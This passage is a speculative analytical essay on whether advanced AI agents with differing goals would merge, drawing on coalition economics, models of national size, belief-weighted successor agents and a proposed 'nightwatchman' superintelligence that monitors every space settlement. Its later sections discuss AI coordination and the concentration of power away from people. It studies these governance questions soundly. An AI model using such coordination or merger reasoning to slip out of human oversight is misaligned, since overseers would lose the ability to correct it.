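Foresight nearly triples the total here without changing what anybody wants. Ray and Vohra also prove that with these costs, any number of agents will always get more than a third of the best possible total, and that 100 agents never form more than seven unions. If a proposed split wasted too much, somebody would propose a full union instead and everyone would accept. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* is less hopeful about multiple unions, reporting that with many countries, Barrett's result still holds if two treaties can form instead of one.

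Ray and Vohra's prediction depends on agents committing in turn and never reopening a deal. If one of the four agents has committed to staying alone but the others can still make it an offer, they could give it 14 to join and keep 6 each, and all four would do better than if it stayed out. Everyone would end up in a single union, but merging on these terms would mean giving the hold-out's goals much more weight than the others'. Each agent would like to be the hold-out, and if all four commit to staying alone at the same moment, each gets only 3.5.

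The Coase theorem is economists' claim that people who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach the best joint outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, expect much worse results because agents first choose, independently, whether to take part in the bargaining at all. In their model the results range from extremely wasteful to fully efficient, but even very small costs of negotiating upset the efficient outcome.

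Ray and Vohra reply that their method would predict full efficiency in Dixit and Olson's model. Suppose a public good is worth funding if at least four of ten agents share its cost. If the agents decide one after another, the first six can decline, and the last four have to pay or go without it. If all ten decide at once, each may decline in the hope that four others will pay. Agents scattered across a galaxy would probably decide without knowing the others' decisions, so Dixit and Olson's more pessimistic assumption may fit them better. Agents that settled the matter before leaving home could decide one after another.

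The incentive to stay outside mostly disappears when there are only two agents. If the paperclip AI refuses to merge, the staple AI has nobody else to merge with, so there is no merger for the paperclip AI to benefit from. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that in their model contracts between two players always lead to an efficient result, while with more players voluntary participation can prevent it. Most stories about merging involve two agents, which makes merging look easier than it would be among ten.

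### Gains that members can keep to themselves

An excludable gain is a benefit that members of a group can keep from outsiders, and it reverses the incentive to stay out. Suppose the union can now withhold the ten agents' public good. An outsider has to provide its own, so it spends 1 unit and ends with ln 1 − 1 = −1, while a member of the full union gets 1.30. The other nine also want the tenth to join, because that raises each of their results from 1.20 to 1.30. If negotiations failed, the tenth would lose 2.30 and each of the others only 0.11, so the tenth has no leverage to demand special terms.

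The gains from merging differ a lot in this respect:

| Source of the gain | What an agent gets if it stays outside while the others merge | Does it want to join? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a race in which shares follow effort | A bigger share, with fewer rivals | No |
| Ending a race that the richest side always wins | Nothing, if the union is richer | Yes, on almost any terms |
| Letting a shared stock regrow | A larger catch from a fuller stock | No |
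| Waiting before starting a project that nobody owns | The project, if it starts while the union waits | No |
| Research that members keep secret | Only its own discoveries | Yes |
| Research into dangers that everyone needs to know about | The findings, free | No |
| Shared factories or a shared black hole | Only what it can build alone | Yes |
| Pooling judgement about dangerous steps | More mistakes, including its own | Yes, if it wants the same result as the others |
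| Banning experiments that could destroy everything | Protection from the others, and freedom to experiment | Only if it has no use for the experiments |
| Moral public goods | The full benefit, free | No |

Which row a race belongs in depends on whether a larger fleet wins everything or only a larger share. In Sandberg's race between two groups that can see each other's plans, the richer one wins everything. A union of eight agents would be richer than either outsider, so the two outsiders would have to join or give up all the unowned stars. Under Dai's rule, a larger fleet wins only a larger share, and the outsiders would do far better than the members.

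An agent that shares the others' goal can lose by staying out of joint decisions about dangerous steps. When the five agents who share a goal and may misjudge an irreversible step all average their estimates, the average result is 0.37. If four of them do so and the fifth acts on its own judgement, the result falls to 0.27 for everyone, including the fifth. Staying out also saves the fifth agent nothing, so it should join. An agent that wants to extract energy from a bubble of vacuum decay does have a reason to free ride, because a ban would stop it from doing something it wants. It would like the others to sign while it remains free to act.

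Some of the largest gains, such as preventing a universal disaster and funding moral public goods, would also go to outsiders. A union could still give outsiders a reason to join by tying these gains to others that it can withhold. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade between members and non-members. Barrett contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no such mechanism. But he also thinks that banning the chemicals benefited industrial countries so much, at so little cost, that each would have done it alone, so Montreal's success is weak evidence about cases where free riding is more tempting. Nordhaus has proposed a similar arrangement for climate policy, in which members put a tariff on imports from countries that stay out.

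Refusing to trade with outsiders may not persuade them to join, because advanced agents that own whole galaxies may have little need for trade, and the union would lose something too. Withholding research would work better, because the union loses almost nothing by keeping a discovery secret. In the example of the ten agents, an agent gains 0.89 by refusing to join, so access to the union's research would have to be worth more than that to persuade it. Secrecy also gives up part of the gain from research, since outsiders then have to repeat the work. The union might prefer to stay small if its discoveries help in a race, and the agents it left out could form a rival union.

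Research can attract agents to a union only while there is something left to discover. An agent that already knows everything useful and securely owns enough stars has no reason to accept a bargain that ties research to moral public goods. A union that wants such agents should therefore make its offer early.

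## What merging costs, and whether a narrower union would do

An agent that would gain by joining a union would also have to live with some policies that suit other members better, and it couldn't leave if the successor turned out badly. A narrower union, such as a treaty or a common police force, might bring most of the gains while requiring members to give up less.

### One policy for unlike members

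Countries face a similar choice. A large country spreads the cost of its courts and its army over more people, but more of those people will dislike the policies they have to share. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) models how these two effects balance.

In their model, people live evenly spread along a line from 0 to 1. A person's place on the line stands for both where they live and which policies they prefer, and each country puts its government in the middle of its own stretch. A government costs k. Somebody right beside it gets a benefit of g, and the benefit falls by ga for each unit of distance. With N equal countries, the average person is 1/(4N) away from their government. The world therefore loses ga/(4N) because policies don't suit people, and pays Nk for governments. The sum of the two is smallest when

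N* = √(ga/4k).

Suppose ga = 100 and k = 1. The best number of countries is then five:

| Countries | Loss from unsuitable policies | Cost of governments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 7 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

If people settle the borders by voting, the model predicts √(ga/2k) countries, or about seven here. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, uses three regions to explain why voters choose too many. In his example, each region would pay 3 per person for its own government, or 1 per person in a union. The union adopts the Centre's policies, which people in the North and the South dislike by 2.5 each. The Centre gains 2 per person from the union, while the other two regions lose 0.5 each. The total gain is 1, so the union is worth having. But two of the three regions would vote to leave,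 because they ignore the Centre's loss.

The Centre could solve this by paying each of the others about 0.83 per person, which would leave every region 0.33 better off. Spolaore notes that regions may not believe a promise of such payments, because a government can change its payments much more easily than a region can change its borders. Italy had to back its promises to the German-speaking province of Bolzano through a 1971 treaty with Austria. Merging agents have a better remedy, since they can write the payment into the successor's goal and check that it is there before they hand anything over.

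The model also bears on whether safe agents would stay apart. *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1996) predicts that countries will break up more often when war becomes less likely. In the formula, defence is part of k. If defence made up three quarters of k and the need for it disappeared, the best number of countries would rise from five to ten. Unions would shrink but not vanish, because members would still have other costs to share. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1946 to 193 in 2012, which fits the prediction, though the end of colonial rule and the collapse of the Soviet Union had causes of their own.

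These numbers shouldn't be taken too literally. *The number and size of nations revisited* (Radax, 2009) recalculated the model with people spread unevenly along the line and found that the prediction of too many countries depends heavily on the even spread. A handful of AIs with very different goals would be far from evenly spread. A review of the economists' later book, published by the Independent Institute, adds that the model ignores competition between small nations, which pushes them to improve their institutions.

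### Different policies in different places

Countries lose a lot from differences among their members mainly because everyone lives under the same laws. As Spolaore points out, differences over private goods are harmless or even useful. If some people like turkey sandwiches and others like chicken, both can have what they want, and a society can use its resources better than if everyone ate the same thing.

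A merged agent could treat most of its territory as private goods. It could run paperclip factories in one galaxy and staple factories in another, provided that its goal makes it divide its output between the parties instead of giving everything to the one with the larger weight. Tailoring output in this way lowers a in the formula. If ga starts at 100, it must fall below 8 for a single union to beat two, so tailoring would have to remove more than 92% of the loss. An agent that can make any item anywhere might achieve that, though nations can't get close.

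Tailoring also reduces the savings from merging. If each territory needs a complete government of its own, the merged agent spends k as many times as separate agents would and saves nothing. It saves only on what all the territories can share, such as the design of an engine.

Some choices have to be the same for everyone. The agents can't both answer an alien message and keep silent, and a ban on dangerous experiments is useless if it applies to only half the galaxies. But separate agents face the same difficulty, since a treaty must also settle on one rule. So differing preferences, which Alesina and Spolaore say limit the size of nations, seem a fairly weak reason for advanced agents not to merge. The agents' disagreements about facts are a bigger problem.

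### Beliefs that move the weights

Averaging two agents' beliefs can leave both expecting to lose, as it did for the two AIs with the alien safe. Suppose instead that the agents want a successor that nobody could improve for both of them, with each judging by its own beliefs. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proved in 2017 that, as this successor makes observations, it must multiply the weight it gives each agent by the probability that agent had assigned to those observations. Influence therefore shifts towards the agent that predicted better.

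Suppose A and B merge with equal weights. A thinks there is an 80% chance that a distant galaxy is free of dust, and B thinks the chance is 40%. If the galaxy turns out to be clear, the weights move to 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If it is dusty, they move to 1/4 and 3/4. Each agent expects, by its own beliefs, an average weight of about 0.58, so both prefer this arrangement to fixed weights of 1/2.

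In effect, the two agents have made a bet, and their successor will keep betting for them on every question where they disagreed. If A's odds are right, each such galaxy typically shifts the ratio of the weights by a factor of about 1.4 in A's favour. After 20 galaxies, A's goals would count about 800 times as much as B's. B agreed to this, but it can't reconsider because it no longer exists as a separate agent.

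Separate agents could bet on the same questions with their own resources and stop whenever they liked. Merging agents could also fix the weights permanently, but each would then turn down a deal it expects to profit from. Dai doubts very advanced AIs would have this problem. He expects them to use decision methods that still work after a merger, and he suspects updateless decision theory may already be one. Under that theory, an agent chooses its whole plan in advance and doesn't revise its probabilities along the way. Dai also said he hadn't spent much time on the question.

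### A choice that lasts

A single mistake by a merged agent can affect everything it controls, and the merger itself might be such a mistake. If the parties overlook a flaw in the successor's goals, nobody else will have the resources to correct it.

People who design institutions for the far future worry about this too. The forum essay *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that new institutions be explicitly temporary, lapsing unless members renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements.

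Agents could also try to make a merger temporary by building a successor that divides its holdings after a million years and restores the original agents from stored copies. They would have to agree beforehand on how to divide things that did not yet exist, and any matter in a shared black hole would stay there. The successor would also need a goal that gives it no reason to delay the division. A treaty that expires is much simpler because its members continue to exist while it is in force.

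### What a gain is worth

An agent that merges accepts some risk of losing everything, and how much risk is sensible depends on the shape of its values. In Dai's model of the two galaxies, each player ends with 0.75 units if they race and 1 unit if they don't. For an agent that values resources in proportion to their amount, that is 33% more of what it wants. Other agents would gain much less, or much more:

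| What x units are worth to the agent | After the race, x = 0.75 | Without it, x = 1 | Largest risk of ending with nothing that it would accept to avoid the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: x | 0.75 | 1 | 25% |
| Diminishing: √x | 0.87 | 1 | 13% |
| Nearly satisfied: 1 − e^(−20x) | 0.9999997 | 0.999999998 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| All or nothing: 1 if x is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | Anything short of certainty |

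The nearly satisfied agent gets almost all it wants from its first quarter of a unit. It would still race as hard as the proportional agent, because more is always slightly better and nothing in the model is uncertain. But it wouldn't lose much by racing, so it has very little reason to risk merging.

Both proportional and nearly satisfied agents benefit from preventing shared disasters. If cooperation removes a 2.5% chance that somebody triggers vacuum decay and destroys everything, it is worth about 2.5% of total value to each. A satisfied agent would want this protection from its neighbours' experiments but have little use for a merger's other benefits, so a common enforcer with a few narrow tasks would suit it well.

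### A nightwatchman in every settlement

In August 2026, Forethought proposed an enforcer of that kind. Forethought would put an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) on every probe that leaves the solar system. Its list of duties would be short, like that of the "nightwatchman state", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a government that only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its citizens.

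The proposal assumes that defence is strong, so each star or galaxy can govern itself with little danger of conquest. Forethought argues that a single rogue settlement could still waste shared resources in a race to expand, set off a disaster that destroys everyone, or create enormous suffering that its neighbours could not stop. Like Stone, Forethought expects that with so many settlements slowly drifting apart in culture, some would go wrong.

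A government in a distant capital couldn't deal with this. Historically, empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, whereas news of a crime could take millions of years to cross between galaxies. So the enforcer has to be on the spot already, and it has to prevent violations instead of punishing them. Under the proposal:

- The nightwatchman keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else in its settlement. It may have to monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligence that the settlers build.
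- No probe leaves the settlement without a copy of the nightwatchman, or in breach of agreed rules against racing.
- It blocks whatever the common code forbids, and it can audit how settlers use their computers and other resources.
- Settlers who make a contract with people at another star can ask the nightwatchmen at both ends to enforce it.
- It may also collect taxes for public goods.
- It accepts changes to its code from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote, or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe.

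Forethought says that the nightwatchman must be perfectly reliable, meaning that the expected number of failures, over all settlements and all time, should be far below one. It must also be in place before anyone launches the first probe that could win a race or cause a disaster, because a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later. Forethought therefore suggests delaying expansion, perhaps until technology has almost stopped improving and people know which dangers are real.

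The idea builds on a supplement about space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. The supplement mentions nightwatchmen in passing, as a way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. It also discusses using markets and votes to decide which acts are harmful enough to ban, but Forethought points out that these would not work without a way to enforce the result everywhere. Forethought's version therefore covers disasters and suffering as well as property.

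Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. A bad code could last forever. A broad code that is hard to change could block moral and social progress, while rogue settlers will find a way around one that is narrow or easy to change. Identical nightwatchmen would also share their bugs, and any bug would be serious because the nightwatchmen can overpower everyone. Using many different designs reduces the danger of shared bugs but makes it more likely that at least one design is flawed.

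The trade-off depends on what a flaw would do. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design everywhere, there is a 1% chance that every settlement has it. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is 63%. If the flaw harms only the settlements that use the design, variety is much safer, since the agents will almost certainly lose no more than a few percent of their settlements. But if a single settlement left unguarded by a flaw can destroy the universe, variety is much more dangerous, since it raises the chance of having such a settlement from 1% to 63%.

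Constant surveillance would also make the future worse for anyone who cares a lot about privacy or self-government. Forethought would limit this by having the nightwatchmen watch loosely for tax evasion and very closely for vacuum decay. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect each other. Most lives might come after that point, though nobody would then prevent cruelty inside a galaxy. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

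That guarantee matters even more to the agents considered here, whose holdings are safe from attack. An owner who admits a nightwatchman gives up perfect security against its neighbours and comes to depend on a machine in its own territory that it can't overpower. The owner would accept this only if it could inspect the machine as thoroughly as merging agents inspect their successor. Inspection should be easier because the nightwatchman's job is narrower than a successor's, but a mistake could harm the owner just as much.

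A reader who replied to Forethought would rather learn by trying than hand out the universe at once. People could increase everyone's resources tenfold, look at what went wrong, and repeat. About seven more steps would bring them to each person's share of the Sun's output, and they could find many of the failures while everyone was still close enough to fix them. Separate agents could take the same steps before any of them left home.

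Another objection is that merging could make inequality permanent. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to the scenario's picture of space because the distribution of wealth before advanced AI turns into permanent property rights over galaxies. Any enforcer of property has this effect, and a merger with fixed weights would too, so an agent that expects to grow faster than its neighbours would rather wait to merge.

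### Law and trade

Agents may need neither a nightwatchman nor a merger. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that systems of law, compromise and trade emerge fairly reliably among agents with different values and unequal power. Working within the law usually takes fewer resources than fighting, even for the strong. The legal system could survive even if some AIs coordinate better with each other than with everyone else.

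Barnett also objects to the idea that AIs will suddenly be able to merge. Today's AIs can't, and he expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually. Power would then also become concentrated gradually, so people could notice and perhaps reverse it. He thinks people will probably hand over control of the world while AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do.

One participant in the discussion replied that a gradual start doesn't prevent very advanced AIs from eventually acting as one agent, and this seems right. Barnett's argument is mostly about the transition, when people still have some say, and is less informative about what mature agents would do a million years later.

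Dai responds to such doubts by arguing that human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds. In Dai's view, designers, or competition between AIs, will search far more of the possibilities and find minds that coordinate much better than people. Since coordinating well is a competitive advantage, such minds should spread unless they have to give up something equally useful. Critics objected that an AI's goals might be tangled up with the rest of its neural network, so that nobody could extract and combine them. Dai replied that AIs with separable goals could merge and would outcompete the others.

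That reply is weaker where attackers have little to gain. Competition can remove poor coordinators if stronger rivals take their territory, but a secure agent can coordinate badly forever and keep its stars. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists strong defence, world government and close cooperation between states as things that could stop competition from deciding the future. His example of competition deciding an outcome is farming, which spread although early farmers were less healthy than foragers, because farmers could support more people and won the fights over land. Foragers with perfect defences could have gone on foraging. So Dai's selection argument would apply mainly to the race for unowned stars, where good coordinators could still claim more.

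Strong defence is also a problem for Barnett's view. Courts work because they can take things from people who ignore them, but nobody can take anything from a perfectly secure agent. Losing future trade won't deter an agent that will need nothing from anyone once it has grabbed a galaxy. *On Owning Galaxies* goes further, casting doubt on whether today's property rights will survive advanced AI at all. If agents want law in the ordinary sense, they will have to agree on an enforcer before they become secure, and the result would look a lot like the nightwatchman.

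### Contract, enforcer or merger

The table compares the three for agents that have already agreed to cooperate. None of the three forces an agent to join.

| Gain | Contract | Common enforcer in each settlement | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a race for unowned stars | If the agents can watch every launch site | Yes, by stopping launches | Yes |
| Letting a shared stock regrow | If each can count the other's catch | Yes | Yes |
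| Waiting before an irreversible project | Yes, once somebody owns it | Yes | Yes |
| Research without duplication | Mostly, through licences and a division of work | Mostly, with safer licences | Yes |
| Investments that nobody can describe beforehand | Often not | Little help | Yes |
| A shared black hole | Only if the treaty lasts as long as the hole | Probably, if it guards the hole | Yes |
| Early use of stars by impatient agents, repaid later | Hardly, with a trillion years to wait | Perhaps | Yes |
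| Pooled judgement about dangerous steps | Almost nine tenths, by majority vote | The same, with the vote enforced | Yes, if the successor keeps several independent opinions |
| Preventing disasters that spread everywhere | Poorly, without inspectors on the spot | Yes | Yes, if its colonies keep their goals |
| Moral public goods | Among a few agents that can check on each other | Yes, through taxes | Yes |

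The largest gains from merging are probably preventing disasters, funding moral public goods and avoiding a wasteful race, and a common enforcer achieves these nearly as well. Even a merged agent would probably put something like a nightwatchman in each of its colonies to keep their goals from drifting.

Only a merger fully secures the gains that depend on things no contract can specify. When A adapts a factory to B's needs, an enforcer can make B pay an agreed price, but it can't help if nobody knew beforehand what the work would involve. An enforcer also can't stop agents from exaggerating their estimates unless it can read their minds. A merger removes the reason to exaggerate, and the successor can change its plans without renegotiating.

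Agents could get some of these gains by merging only part of what they own, as oil firms do when they pool their rights to a shared field. A and B could build a joint agent, give it the factory and a few galaxies, and keep everything else. If the joint agent failed, each would lose only what it had put in. But the joint agent would still have to bargain with A and B for anything it lacked, and they would have reasons to mislead it to benefit their own holdings. The more their affairs depended on each other, the more they would have to put in.

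How much a full merger adds probably varies a great deal between agents. Suppose that a contract, an enforcer and a few joint ventures secure all but the last 1% of resources. An agent with proportional values should then merge completely only if doing so adds less than a 1% risk of ending with nothing. The agent with diminishing returns should accept a risk of only half a percent, and the nearly satisfied one about one in 2.2 billion. A full merger may add less than 1% for two agents that each own a galaxy and plan to build much the same things there, but it could add much more for two that constantly need each other's factories in ways neither can foresee.
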